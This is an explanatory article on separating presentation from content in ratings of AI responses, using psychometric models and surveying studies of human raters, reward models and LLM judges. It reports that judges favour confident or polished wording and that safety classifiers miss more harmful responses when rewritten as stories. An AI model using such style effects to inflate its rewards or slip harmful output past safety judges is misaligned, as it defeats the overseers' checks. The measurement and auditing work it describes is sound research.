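# Separating presentation from content in alignment ratings with psychometric models of method variance

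## What would it mean for a rating to reflect presentation rather than content?

A rating of an AI response is a score or verdict that a person or a language model gives to something a language model has written. AI developers collect many ratings, both to train models towards responses that raters like and to compare models. Each rating should measure a quality such as correctness, helpfulness or safety. But ratings also vary with length, layout, tone and confident wording, and a rater who likes a tidy answer may fail to notice that it is wrong.

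Psychologists encountered the same problem in ratings of people more than a century ago. Psychometrics, the statistical study of psychological measurement, has since produced models for estimating method variance, the variation in scores that comes from how an attribute is measured rather than from the attribute itself. Three families of model might do this for AI responses. Generalizability theory divides the variation in scores among the conditions of measurement. A multitrait-multimethod design measures several attributes in several ways and compares the correlations. A bifactor model separates one influence common to all the scores from narrower influences on some of them. Any of these can estimate the share of a rating that is due to presentation, but the estimate means little until we define presentation and specify the total used to calculate the share.

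### Four answers to one question

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which planet in the solar system has the shortest day. Jupiter is right, since it turns once in just under ten hours. Saturn is a little slower, so Saturn is wrong. Now write each answer in two ways. The plain version is one flat sentence. The polished version makes the same statement in a warm, assured tone, with a short heading and the planet's name in bold. A rater scores all four for correctness from 1 to 10, with these invented results:

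| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Right (Jupiter) | 7 | 8 |
| Wrong (Saturn) | 3 | 5 |

The rows differ in content quality, which is how well what a response says meets a stated criterion, here correctness. The columns differ in presentation, which is how a response says it, including length, formatting, tone, confidence and anything else that could change while the content stays the same. The polished Jupiter answer is a presentation version of the plain one, meaning a rewrite that keeps the content. The rater could be an annotator (a person) or a judge (a language model). Scores like these are scalar ratings. In a pairwise preference, the rater sees two responses and only picks the better one.

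*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a test set for reward models, includes a real example that fills three of the four cells. (A reward model is a judge that developers train to score a response with a single number, usually from examples of human preferences.) The example has three explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one named quantum superposition and got a reward of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered the reward by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false sentence raised its reward by 0.19, to 4.66. The example lacks the correct sentence with the same added clause, so it can't show whether padding helps every answer or mainly the wrong ones. The benchmark itself fills this gap by including every right and every wrong response in three styles.

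### The rating as a sum

With all the cells in hand, one can write a rating X as a sum:

X = μ + C + P + CP + R + CR + PR + E

Here μ is the overall average, C is the effect of content quality, and P is the effect of presentation. CP is their interaction, or how much the effect of presentation depends on the content. R is the rater's general severity or leniency, CR is the rater's particular response to certain content, and PR is the rater's particular taste in presentation. E is error, which includes both the variation that would appear if the same rater scored the same response again and any effect specific to one combination of rater, content and presentation.

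The layout is old. Classical test theory, the standard account of measurement error in psychology, has only a true score and an error, X = T + E. *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), a set of teaching slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), explains that generalizability theory replaces the single error with several, one for each condition of measurement and each combination of conditions. The slides use people, writing tasks and raters. Replacing people with content and writing tasks with presentation gives the equation above.

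The invented table has one rater, so it shows only the first few terms. The average of the four scores is 5.75. Right answers average 7.5 and wrong ones 4, so C is +1.75 for right and −1.75 for wrong. Polished answers average 6.5 and plain ones 5, so P is +0.75 for polished and −0.75 for plain. The interaction is plus or minus 0.25 in each cell, because polish added one point to the right answer and two to the wrong one. The polished Saturn answer comes to 5.75 − 1.75 + 0.75 + 0.25 = 5.

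Rater terms can be large. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 judges scored 977 Portuguese-language essays written for ENEM, a Brazilian school examination. Differences in severity between judges made up 16.7% of the variation in scores, second only to differences between essays, and the harshest and mildest judges differed by 219 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The analysis has no separate term for presentation because each essay exists in only one wording, so any points that all 12 judges add for fluent prose count as a difference between essays. In psychometric terms, presentation is a hidden facet of this study, meaning a condition that the study does not vary separately, so that its effect merges with something else.

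A pairwise preference depends on the difference between two such sums. If the same rater judges both responses, μ and R drop out, so a harsh judge and a mild one can agree on every pair. When the plain Jupiter answer is compared with the polished Saturn answer, content favours Jupiter by 3.5 points, presentation favours Saturn by 1.5, the interactions cancel, and Jupiter wins by 2. If Jupiter had been the polished answer and Saturn the plain one, Jupiter would have won by 5. Jupiter wins either way, so a single preference doesn't show the effect of presentation unless presentation reversed the verdict, as it did with Schrödinger's cat. This is why, as *Patterning in Practice* (2026) notes, a reward model that relies on length or formatting does well on pairs where the right answer is more elaborate and badly on pairs where the wrong answer is.

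### From sums to shares

To turn effects into shares, we need the variance, which is the average squared distance of scores from their mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the scores. The total variance for the four answers is 3.69. Content contributes 1.75² = 3.06, presentation 0.75² = 0.56 and the interaction 0.25² = 0.06. These variance components are 83%, 15% and 2% of the total. They add up to the total only because the table is a crossed design, in which every kind of content appears with every kind of presentation.

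Reliability is the share of the variance that is not random error. Suppose the rater scores the four answers many times and the scores vary randomly, with an error variance of 0.41. The total variance is then 4.10 and the reliability is 0.90, which most researchers would find respectable. But content accounts for only 75% of the total variance. The other 15 points of reliability come from the rater's consistent preference for polish, which counts toward reliability because it repeats from one scoring to the next, as a correct judgment does.

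Published explanations can hide this. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) explains a reliability of 0.7 as 70% true quality differences and 30% measurement error. But it estimates quality from the judge's own ratings, without any human reference, so a consistent preference for bold headings would count toward the 70%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a chapter of a textbook on measuring AI systems, states more directly that a biased judge can be perfectly reliable and still invalid, and that agreement from a second judge doesn't help if both have the same bias.

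Validity is the extent to which scores reflect the attribute they are meant to measure, called the trait. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, put reliability and validity on one scale. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between two attempts by methods as different as possible. Asking one judge twice about the polished Saturn answer is near the reliability end, while comparing its score with an astronomer's verdict on the bare claim is near the validity end.

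A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 through 0 to 1. A latent factor is an unobserved variable that a researcher infers from such correlations, and its loading on a score is how strongly it affects that score. Suppose a large set of responses is scored for correctness and safety, and the two traits are unrelated, each with a variance of 1. Suppose also that polish is a factor with a variance of 1 and a loading of 0.5 on both scores, and that there is no error. Each score then has a variance of 1 + 0.5² = 1.25, and the part they share is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The scores therefore have a correlation of 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.20, even though correctness and safety are unrelated.

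Someone who sees only the 0.20 can't tell that polish produced it. A mixture of harsh and lenient raters would also produce it, as would raters who score a response higher on everything because they like it.

### Three meanings of "method"

This ambiguity predates AI. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike described halo, which Saal (1980) defines as a rater's tendency to think of a person as generally good or generally inferior, resulting in high correlations between supposedly different qualities. One of Thorndike's examples was a correlation of .63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voices, which he thought unreasonably high. Campbell and Fiske recognized that common sense is a poor guide to what is too high, since two traits may really go together. In 1959 they proposed measuring several traits by several methods, so that agreement on a trait across methods could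 be compared with agreement between traits within one method. Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed generalizability theory. The first article appeared in 1963, according to Shavelson and Webb in *Generalizability Theory*. Brennan and Liao (2020) report in *Generalizability Theory References* that most researchers date the theory from the 1972 monograph by Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam, but add that it could be traced to the 1920s.

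None of these people had chatbots in mind, and when we apply their vocabulary to AI responses, "method" can refer to at least three things.

"Method" can mean the rater. Campbell and Fiske suggest treating each rater as a separate method when they discuss a 1937 study of halo, and the severity differences that Sunkavalli measured are method effects in this sense. A second judge that scored each of the four planet answers two points lower would change the method without changing the responses.

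"Method" can mean the presentation of the response, though this fits the older theory less closely, because Campbell and Fiske were writing about instruments. Some features of a test represent the trait, and others could equally appear in a test of something else. Bold headings resemble the second kind, since they can accompany a correct claim, a false one or a dangerous one. But headings belong to the response being rated, not to the instrument. A psychologist can give people a questionnaire or an interview, whereas a chatbot's response arrives in a single presentation, and the only way to get another is to rewrite the response, which may change its content.

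A rating can also reflect the rater's overall impression, an effect called halo. In ratings of AI responses, as in ratings of people, halo is the correlation among a rater's separate scores beyond what the true attributes explain. A judge that scores the polished Saturn answer for correctness, helpfulness and safety in one pass may raise all three scores because its overall impression is favorable.

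Presentation and overall impression are easy to confuse because one often causes the other. Leising, Borgstede and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?*, describe how this happens in ratings of people. Facial symmetry makes a person attractive, raters like attractive people, and they then rate the people they like as more intelligent. Good layout could raise a rating of correctness in the same way. But either effect can occur without the other. An assured tone might raise only the correctness score, which is a presentation effect without halo. Raters might also like a correct answer enough to score it higher for clarity, which is halo that starts from content.

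Scores can also correlate without any method effect. Leising and colleagues list three ways this can happen: the two attributes share a cause, one affects the other, or the words for them overlap in meaning, as with "punctual" and "reliable". Wrong answers are usually unhelpful, so an unbiased rater's scores for correctness and helpfulness should correlate, and calling the whole correlation halo would overstate the problem.

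The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook uses "methods" in another sense, to mean benchmark formats such as multiple choice and open-ended questions. A large "method share" can therefore refer to entirely different things in two studies.

### When presentation is what the rater should rate

So far the four answers have been judged only on correctness, which makes polish irrelevant. If the criterion were clarity for a twelve-year-old, some of that polish would be part of what the rating should measure. Campbell and Fiske describe the line between trait and method as "relative to the test constructor's intent", because what one tester wants to remove another may want to study. Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, similarly points out that the theory presumes no particular definition of a facet (a condition of measurement that can vary), and that the investigator decides which prompts and raters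 belong.

Actual rating schemes often include presentation in what they rate. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) concerns the qualifying examination for Poland's National Board of Appeal, in which candidates write a legal judgment. One of the criteria covers style and language, including vocabulary, clarity and proper legal usage. A marker would be right to give extra points for good wording under that criterion, but wrong to do so under legal analysis. Liu and colleagues describe reward models with separate outputs for correctness, readability and verbosity. A presentation effect of zero on the readability or verbosity output would be a defect.

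Whether a rewrite has kept the content also depends on the criterion. In the chat portion of *RM-Bench*, the correct responses average 351 tokens (word fragments) in their detailed plain-text form and 40 in their concise form. A summary about a ninth as long can preserve an answer's correctness but hardly its completeness, so if the raters are scoring helpfulness, part of what looks like a length effect may be a fair reward for information. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) treat a scientific idea as substance plus presentation style and use a language model to rewrite only the style, but their "verbose" rewrite adds detail to the description, and some readers would call detail substance. Confidence is presentation when the criterion is whether the stated fact is true, but it is most of the content when the criterion is whether the response is honest about its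 uncertainty.

Overall helpfulness is probably the hardest case, because it covers accuracy, completeness and ease of reading without specifying how much each should count. Two researchers could agree on every score in a dataset of helpfulness ratings and still disagree about how much of the variance came from things that shouldn't affect the rating.

### Why the share is not a property of the rater

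Suppose the criterion is settled, and a judge adds exactly half a point to every polished response, regardless of its content. The judge still has no single presentation share, because the share depends on which responses the judge has scored.

A shift that affects only some responses has a variance equal to its square, times the fraction of responses that get it, times the fraction that do not. If the shift is 0.5 and half the responses are polished, the variance is 0.5² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625. Suppose content is the only other source of variance. When content quality has a standard deviation of 1, its variance is 1, and presentation makes up 0.0625 / 1.0625, or about 6% of the total. If the same judge rates responses that are closer in quality, with a standard deviation of 0.2, content variance falls to 0.04 and presentation makes up 0.0625 / 0.1025, or about 61%.

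The shares also depend on the proportion of responses that are polished. If one in ten is polished, the two shares fall to about 2% and 36%. If all are polished, both are zero, although the judge still adds half a point to each response.

These conditions can easily arise in practice. As models improve, more of their answers to ordinary questions are right, so the content of two strong models' responses may vary little. A judge that looked sound on a mix of good and bad responses may then be ranking mostly by style. Reliability also depends on how much content varies. With an error variance of 0.1, a judge that responds only to content has a reliability of 0.91 on the varied responses and 0.29 on the similar ones. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) therefore objects to a published claim that a reliability below 0.7 shows that a model lacks the basic capability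 to judge, since reliability also depends on how much the scored samples vary in quality.

Variance in ratings is harder to divide between content and presentation when the two are correlated. Liu and colleagues observe that makers of earlier benchmarks often took the good response from a strong model and the bad one from a weak model, so the two could differ in style as well as quality. If the content standard deviation stays at 1 and half the responses still get the half-point shift, but better answers also tend to be the polished ones, with a correlation of 0.6, the total variance is 1 + 0.0625 + 0.3 = 1.3625. The 0.3, which is 22% of the total, comes from content and presentation varying together, and there is no correct way to assign it to either. A crossed design avoids the problem by making the correlation zero, but its responses may look little like the ones people receive, so its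 variance shares describe the experiment and may not carry over to ordinary use.

The half-point shift is more plausibly a property of the judge, because it does not depend on how the other responses in the set vary. Ji and colleagues define it as the score of the rewritten idea minus the score of the original. The shift can still differ between responses. In the planet example, polish added one point to the right answer's score and two to the wrong one's, so the average shift depends on what share of the answers are wrong. A small shift is also not enough to recommend a judge, because a judge that gives every idea the same score has a shift of zero. For this reason, Ji and colleagues also test whether a judge scores an idea with stronger substance above a weaker one.

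## How much do ratings move when only the presentation changes?

The direct way to measure the effect of presentation is to have the same rater score a response and a rewrite of it that keeps the content but changes the presentation. The difference between the two scores is the effect of presentation, plus some error. In this section, "method" therefore means the presentation of the response, except in one experiment where it means the rater's overall impression. If the rewrite also changes the content, the difference in scores no longer isolates presentation, so checking the content matters as much as the size of the effect.

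### Annotators and assertive answers

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports an early experiment with human raters. Five language models answered how-to questions, summarised news articles and wrote product descriptions. One instruction asked for a cautious and uncertain reply, another asked for an authoritative and persuasive one, and a baseline did not specify a tone. Crowdworkers, who could not see these instructions, marked each answer for errors and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

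This design changes more than tone because the models wrote every answer from scratch. The cautious instruction raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the cautious answers tended to be shorter and contain fewer claims that could be wrong. Hosking and colleagues excluded the refusals and annotated 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

| Instruction on tone | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
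|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

By the researchers' count, assertive answers had about twice as many factual errors as cautious ones, but by the crowdworkers' count they had less than a third as many. Someone with only the crowdworkers' figures would conclude that an assertive tone makes a model more accurate. Not every change of style misleads people this way. When the instruction was to use simple or complex language instead, the crowdworkers found errors in 5.1% of the simple answers and 4.4% of the complex ones, and the researchers also found more errors in the simple answers. The researchers' count is a fairly weak standard of comparison, though, because they wrote the paper and knew what they were testing, and because they checked only 300 answers across five instructions, or about 60 for each rate.

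In one experiment from the same paper, the "method" is the annotator's overall impression of an answer. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo showed annotators some answers that a model had written for a different request. This made the answers irrelevant but no less accurate, and the instructions told annotators to judge accuracy regardless of the request. Annotators still marked these answers more often both as factually wrong and as self-contradictory, but did not mark them as repetitive more often. This halo effect starts from a real fault in the content, the answer's irrelevance.

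*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a later and much larger experiment with 5,151 American adults who use generative AI at least monthly. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer to a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a pushed block or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Participants were randomly assigned to see a right or a wrong answer. About 4,100 of them also saw a cue of high or low confidence. The cue was a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence in the answer itself next to icons for its sources.

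On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated accuracy at 3.77 on average for answers with a high-confidence cue and 3.62 for answers with a low-confidence cue. The averages for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62, so the cue changed perceived accuracy as much as actual correctness did, by about a sixth of a standard deviation. The analysis detected no difference between the cue's effect on right answers and its effect on wrong ones.

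That result probably reflects the participants' difficulty in telling right answers from wrong ones as much as the cue's influence. One wrong answer multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, and another gave a starting dose of the drug that was five times the usual one, but neither error stands out to someone who has forgotten school physics or never taken the drug. Once Warren and colleagues revealed which answers were right, trust in right and wrong answers differed by 1.9 standard deviations, and the kind of cue no longer had a detectable effect.

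Most of these cues were interface labels, not wording. The one cue written into the answer, "Not many sources list these same instructions", was partly content because it is a claim about sources. The experiment supports the earlier finding about confidence but does not replicate it, because participants did not have to find errors.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares how people and models judge pairs of responses altered to differ in length, structure, jargon, vagueness or sycophancy (agreeing with the user). Its measure of mismatch between reward models and people exceeded 50% for vagueness and jargon but was about 15% for structure. Language models prompted to act as evaluators differed from people most on length and vagueness. A presentation effect can be large even when the mismatch is small, because people and a model that favor bullet points equally will match perfectly.

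### Judges and confident wording

*RM-Bench* (2024), the crossed test set described earlier, tests judges with three right and three wrong responses to each prompt, which allow nine comparisons. As *AdaJudge* (2026) explains, three comparisons are between responses in the same style, three give the right response the more elaborate style, and the three hard ones give the wrong response the more elaborate style. On the hard comparisons, Liu and colleagues found that even state-of-the-art reward models chose the right response 46.6% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%.

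Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, tested more recent judges on much longer texts. They used 504 papers from the 2026 round of ICLR, a machine learning conference, half of them accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in four styles: high confidence, low confidence, native academic English and non-native academic English, without introducing grammatical mistakes. The researchers told it to leave the scope of each claim and the evidence for it unchanged. Six other models then reviewed each version separately and rated it from 1 to 10.

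| Judge | Confident version rated higher | Cautious version rated higher | Tie | Average difference in rating | Standard deviation of repeated ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 72% | 0.1 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 54% | 0.4 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 37% | 0.2 | 1.24 |
| Gemma3 | 52% | 9% | 39% | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 55% | 0.3 | 0.49 |
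| GLM4.7 | 55% | 19% | 26% | 0.8 | 0.85 |

All six judges favoured the confident version more often than the cautious one, from 1.3 times as often (Gemini) to 7 times as often (Claude). The last column shows the standard deviation across repeated reviews, based on ten papers that each judge reviewed ten times without any change. For every judge, the average effect of confidence is smaller than this standard deviation, so one pair of reviews is weak evidence of the effect. Over hundreds of papers the effect is clear, and it changes which papers are accepted. With 4.5 as the bar for acceptance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 21.0% of papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their cautious version.

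The native and non-native versions show roughly how many such reversals to expect when wording has no consistent effect. The same judge accepted 7.5% of papers only in the native version and 8.5% only in the non-native one, and none of the six judges significantly preferred either style. To check that the experiment could detect such a preference, Macharla Vasu and colleagues told three judges to give substantial weight to linguistic style. The native versions then won between 2.2 and 6.8 times as often, so the null result is informative.

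Most of the confidence effect comes from lower scores for cautious writing. All six judges scored the cautious versions significantly below the unaltered papers, but only two scored the confident versions significantly above them. The rewriting also changed the number of hedges (words such as "may" and "appears") much more in the cautious versions. The originals had 1.5 hedges per thousand words, the confident versions 0.8 and the cautious versions 13.6. In a further test on three of the judges, adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores every time, while removing emphatic words had a smaller effect.

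A judge model can agree closely with human reviewers and still be swayed by wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most lopsided preference for confident wording of all the judges, yet it scored 0.882 on the paper's index of agreement with human ratings of the original papers, above the 0.835 between one human and another.

The rewrites scored close to 1 on automatic measures of content similarity to the originals. A separate score for factual consistency was lowest for the cautious versions, at 0.895, and rose to 0.935 after the researchers removed hedges and emphatic words, so part of the shortfall comes from the hedges. Similarity scores are not much help here, because hedging changes the claim as well as the tone. "The treatment may work" is a weaker claim than "the treatment works", and a reviewer who gives it a lower rating might be responding to either the tone or the claim.

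### Stability and sensitivity

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, place hedges on the other side of the line. Their judges assess whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence, and under that criterion deleting a hedge changes the content. They measure two properties of a judge:

S = the probability that the verdict stays the same after a content-preserving edit

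R = the probability that the verdict changes after a content-changing edit

S is the judge's stability and R its sensitivity. A judge that gave every planet answer a 6 would have S = 1 and R = 0. If a judge reversed its verdict after any edit, even a new bullet point, it would have S = 0 and R = 1. Averaging S and R would not identify either problem, because both judges would score 0.5, the same as a judge with middling values of each. R also means little without S. A judge that reverses its verdict after 32% of all edits, regardless of what they change, has R = 0.32, and only its S of 0.68 shows that it is reacting at random.

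Chen and colleagues used one family of models to write the edits, a second to check them mechanically and a third to do the judging. Three human annotators decided whether each edit changed the claim, independently comparing 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence had been edited. An edit counted only if the majority agreed that it had its intended effect. Of the 288 edits meant to change the content, 246 passed, as did 96 of the 190 meant to preserve it.

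Across seven judges and four domains, stability (S) averaged 0.945 and sensitivity (R) averaged 0.319. The stability figure is partly a choice, because the researchers converted each judge's graded scores into verdicts using a cutoff that kept S at 0.90 or higher. Sensitivity was low at these cutoffs. The most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56% of the content changes, and the least sensitive, Llama 4 Scout, detected 9%. Most of the seven are the smaller and cheaper models of their families, so larger judges might do better.

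Judges noticed some changes much more easily than others. Strengthening a quantifier, say from "some" to "all", changed the verdict 45% of the time, as did extending a claim to a neighbouring domain. Removing a hedge changed it only 21% of the time. In the conference reviews, judges rewarded papers for having fewer hedges. The tasks differ, but both results would follow if judges tended to assume that confident sentences were well supported.

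The stability figure also doesn't cover changes in length. Chen and colleagues had planned two content-preserving edits that add words, but their annotators did not agree enough that the content was unchanged. Agreement was 0.69 for padding and 0.40 for elaboration, below the preset minimum of 0.75, while it was at least 0.97 for changes of format, register and word order. Part of the problem was that some padding phrases, such as "as is well known", assert something. After a filter removed such phrases, one of the three annotators still held that describing a thing more precisely changes the claim being made about it. Since people can disagree about this even for a single sentence, experiments that lengthen whole answers "without changing the content" need to check each time that the content is unchanged.

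### Substance against packaging

Ji and colleagues measured both properties on whole research ideas and added a test in which substance and style conflict. They drew 600 ideas from conference papers, and a language model wrote 15 variants of each. Some variants change only the presentation, using language that is grand, overconfident or stresses novelty. Others remove the support for the idea, introduce a logical flaw or add useful information. Judges scored each variant for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. In some runs, they were also given abstracts of related papers.

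Across four general-purpose judges and three kinds of background, an idea's score in a given style differed from its score after a neutral paraphrase by an average of 0.566 points. This average absolute difference is the style bias index. The published formula also subtracts the plain version's score from both scores, but that cancels. In pairs where one variant had better substance, the judges scored that variant higher 50.4% of the time. The figure was 55.4% when the better idea was written plainly and the worse one was presented persuasively.

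These averages may overstate how much style biases the scores. Because the index uses absolute differences, random variation adds to it instead of cancelling out. If a judge's repeated scores for one text varied normally with a standard deviation of 0.5, two of those scores would differ by 0.56 on average, even with no style effect. Several of the conference reviewers varied by about that much on their own scale, so the index is hard to interpret without repeated scores from these judges. The index also includes clarity, which moved the most (1.185 points) and which a rewrite can actually improve.

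Because a tie counts as a failure, the 50.4% average is not quite equivalent to chance, and individual models varied widely. Without background literature, Qwen3.5-4B recognized the better substance 86% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 2% of the time. Excluding Llama-3.1-8B raises the two average rates to about 62% and 70%. The results for OpenReviewer, a judge trained for scientific reviewing, show why all the measures are necessary. With background papers from the field, it had a style index of only 0.078 but never scored the better idea higher.

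Two annotators checked the rewrites against the originals, using 40 pairs for each style. They judged that the scientific substance had survived in 97.5% of the paraphrases and 87.5% of the versions that combined three kinds of promotional language. They judged the quality unchanged in only 82.5% of the combined versions, so about one in six of those may have deserved a different score.

Telling judges to allow for style barely changed the results. Ji and colleagues trained a small model to describe each text's style to the judge. This raised the two recognition rates to 75.9% and 89.9% but lowered the style index only to 0.501, so it improved judges' recognition of substance more than it reduced their reaction to style.

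### Labels that surface features can reproduce

Developers usually check a judge by its agreement with an existing set of labels. This check can miss a judge that mostly reacts to style if style also predicts the labels. Chen's team audited five public label sets with predictors that used only surface features such as length, punctuation, formatting and character patterns, not meaning. Four of the sets consist of response pairs with one marked as preferred, so guessing would match 50% of the labels on average. The predictors matched 54.7% of the labels in RM-Bench, 62.4% in both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. The fifth set, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of individual responses, and the predictors' agreement with them was barely above chance.

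RewardBench's makers tried to control for length by keeping preferred responses from being longer than rejected ones, but this reversed the length cue instead of removing it. The preferred response is shorter in 59.7% of pairs in the released set, so always picking the shorter response beats chance. *RM-Bench* did best, most likely because of its crossed design.

The 67.4% for MT-Bench is harder to interpret because content and presentation vary together in that set. The voters may have favoured length and layout for their own sake, or the longer answers may have contained more of what they wanted. Either way, a judge's 67% agreement with those votes is poor evidence that the judge evaluates content, because the predictor matches the votes as often without using content.

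### Safety ratings

Judges rating safety may respond to the manner of a refusal. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested this in *Safer or Luckier?* with 11 judges and 2,303 pairs of responses to prompts about misinformation, self-harm and other risks. They added an apology to the start of a response ("I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this"), a false citation, or a closing offer of further help, or had a model reword the response at greater length. They left the harmful text in place. The paper calls the closing offer "halo", which is confusing here because the offer is a feature of presentation.

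The researchers ran two tests. In the first, the judge compared a response with an edited copy of itself, where the right answer is a tie. In the second, the judge compared responses from two different models, and the researchers measured how much one model's win rate changed when they added the feature to all its responses.

| Edit | Net preference for the edited copy over the original (percentage points) | Change in a model's win rate (percentage points) |
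|---|---|---|
| Apology | −49 to +97 | −8 to +15 |
| False citation | −48 to +2 | −8 to 0 |
| Longer wording | −25 to +8 | −2 to 0 |
| Offer of help | −17 to +10 | −1 to +2 |

Each range covers the 11 judges. GPT-4 Turbo chose the copy with the apology almost every time, while Command R tended to choose the copy without it and Command R Plus nearly always gave the correct answer, a tie. Citations and extra length tended to count against a response, although they are supposed to help it.

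The two columns differ so much because only one test holds the content equal. When a response is compared with its own copy, even a judge's slight preference for apologies decides the verdict. An apology can change the verdict between two models' responses only if the responses are close enough in safety. Comparing different models is closer to ordinary use, and there the apology was still enough to reorder models of similar safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also found that judges who agreed more with human annotators were not necessarily more robust.

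*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) changed the style of the whole response. A language model rewrote 100 responses, half harmful and half safe, as bullet points, formal news or stories. Human annotators then labelled the rewrites without access to the original labels, and the two sets of labels matched in at least 99% of cases for every style. This is the best content check of any experiment here, because the annotators applied the same criterion as the judges instead of only looking for similar wording.

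Three of the four judges missed more harmful responses when the responses were presented as stories. The judge from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, missed 12% of them in their original form and 36% as stories. ShieldGemma's miss rate rose from 50% to 70% and WildGuard's from 2% to 12%, while LLaMA Guard's fell slightly. The test used 50 harmful responses, so the largest change amounts to 12 responses and these figures are rough.

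The same three judges also flagged fewer safe responses as harmful when the responses were written as stories. HarmBench's false-alarm rate fell from 22% to 14%. A narrative style seems to have made the judges more likely to rate any response as safe, though the effect was larger on harmful responses. Bullet points changed the rate of missed harm by no more than 2 percentage points, so Eiras and colleagues did not find a general weakness to changes of style.

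### From an effect to a share of variance

When a check confirms that the content stayed the same, this kind of experiment shows that the rewrite caused the change in score, because the researchers decided which version each rater saw. It estimates the effect of that particular rewrite on those raters and responses.

Warren's figures are enough to calculate shares of variance for one experiment. A difference of 0.15 between two equal groups contributes 0.15² × 0.25 = 0.0056 to the variance. The ratings had a total variance of about 0.83, so the confidence cue accounts for 0.7% of it, and the correctness of the answer accounts for another 0.7%. These shares depend on the researchers' design decisions. If the confidence cues had been strong enough to double the difference, their share would have been about four times as large. Each participant saw only one screenshot, so the remaining variance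 also includes differences in how severely participants rate, which makes both shares look small.

Ordinary responses vary differently from an experimenter's versions. The cautious versions of the conference papers had nine times as many hedges as the originals, so the rating gap between cautious and confident versions probably overstates how much hedging contributes to the spread of ratings among real submissions. Other features that nobody altered, such as the quality of the figures, may contribute more.

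Presentation can also add variance to ratings without changing their average. Suppose native phrasing raised the ratings of half the papers by 0.5 and lowered the others by 0.5. The average effect would be zero, as it nearly was in the conference experiment, but phrasing would still add 0.25² = 0.0625 to the variance of the ratings. With only one review of each version, a researcher cannot distinguish these paper-by-paper effects from variation between repeated reviews. To estimate how much of the variance in ordinary ratings comes from presentation, the researcher would need repeated scores for several versions of each response and data on how often each kind of presentation occurs among the responses people actually receive.

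## Can regression on length and formatting remove the presentation effect?

Those experiments need a rewritten version of every response, which most rating data don't include. A simpler approach is to measure presentation in the existing responses. Researchers count the words, headings and bullet points, add the counts to a regression, and subtract the part of the ratings that the counts predict. A regression estimates how much an outcome changes with each of several variables while the others stay fixed. Unlike a factor model, this approach uses only observed variables, and a short script can measure every presentation feature in the equation. "Method" here means the presentation of the response, except in one framework that also models the rater.

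### Style as a term in the Bradley-Terry model

On Arena, a website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. The Bradley-Terry model turns these votes into a ranking. It gives each AI model a strength β, chosen so that the following equation predicts the votes as well as possible:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

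The function σ converts any number into a probability. A difference in strength of 0 gives a 50% chance of winning, and a difference of 0.405 gives 60%.

In August 2024 the site's operators added style to the equation, a change described in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024):

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each z is the difference between the two answers in length, headers, bold text or lists, and each γ is the weight voters give that difference. The strengths now describe how the models would compare if their answers did not differ in these four ways. Statisticians have long used extra terms like these, for example to allow for home advantage, which *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) includes as an option.

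A difference of 20 tokens matters more between short answers than between long ones, so LMSYS divides each difference by the sum of the two values. The result is 20 / 1,020 = 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and 20 / 60 = 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. LMSYS then puts these results on a common scale so the weights are comparable.

Length-controlled AlpacaEval, which Yann Dubois, Percy Liang and Tatsunori Hashimoto introduced earlier in 2024, applies a similar logistic regression to an LLM judge's verdicts instead of human votes. It divides the length difference by its standard deviation and applies the tanh function. A response one standard deviation longer gets a value of 0.76, and one two standard deviations longer gets 0.96. The maximum is 1, so further length adds little to the value. Setting the length term to zero in the fitted equation gives a predicted win rate for responses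 of equal length.

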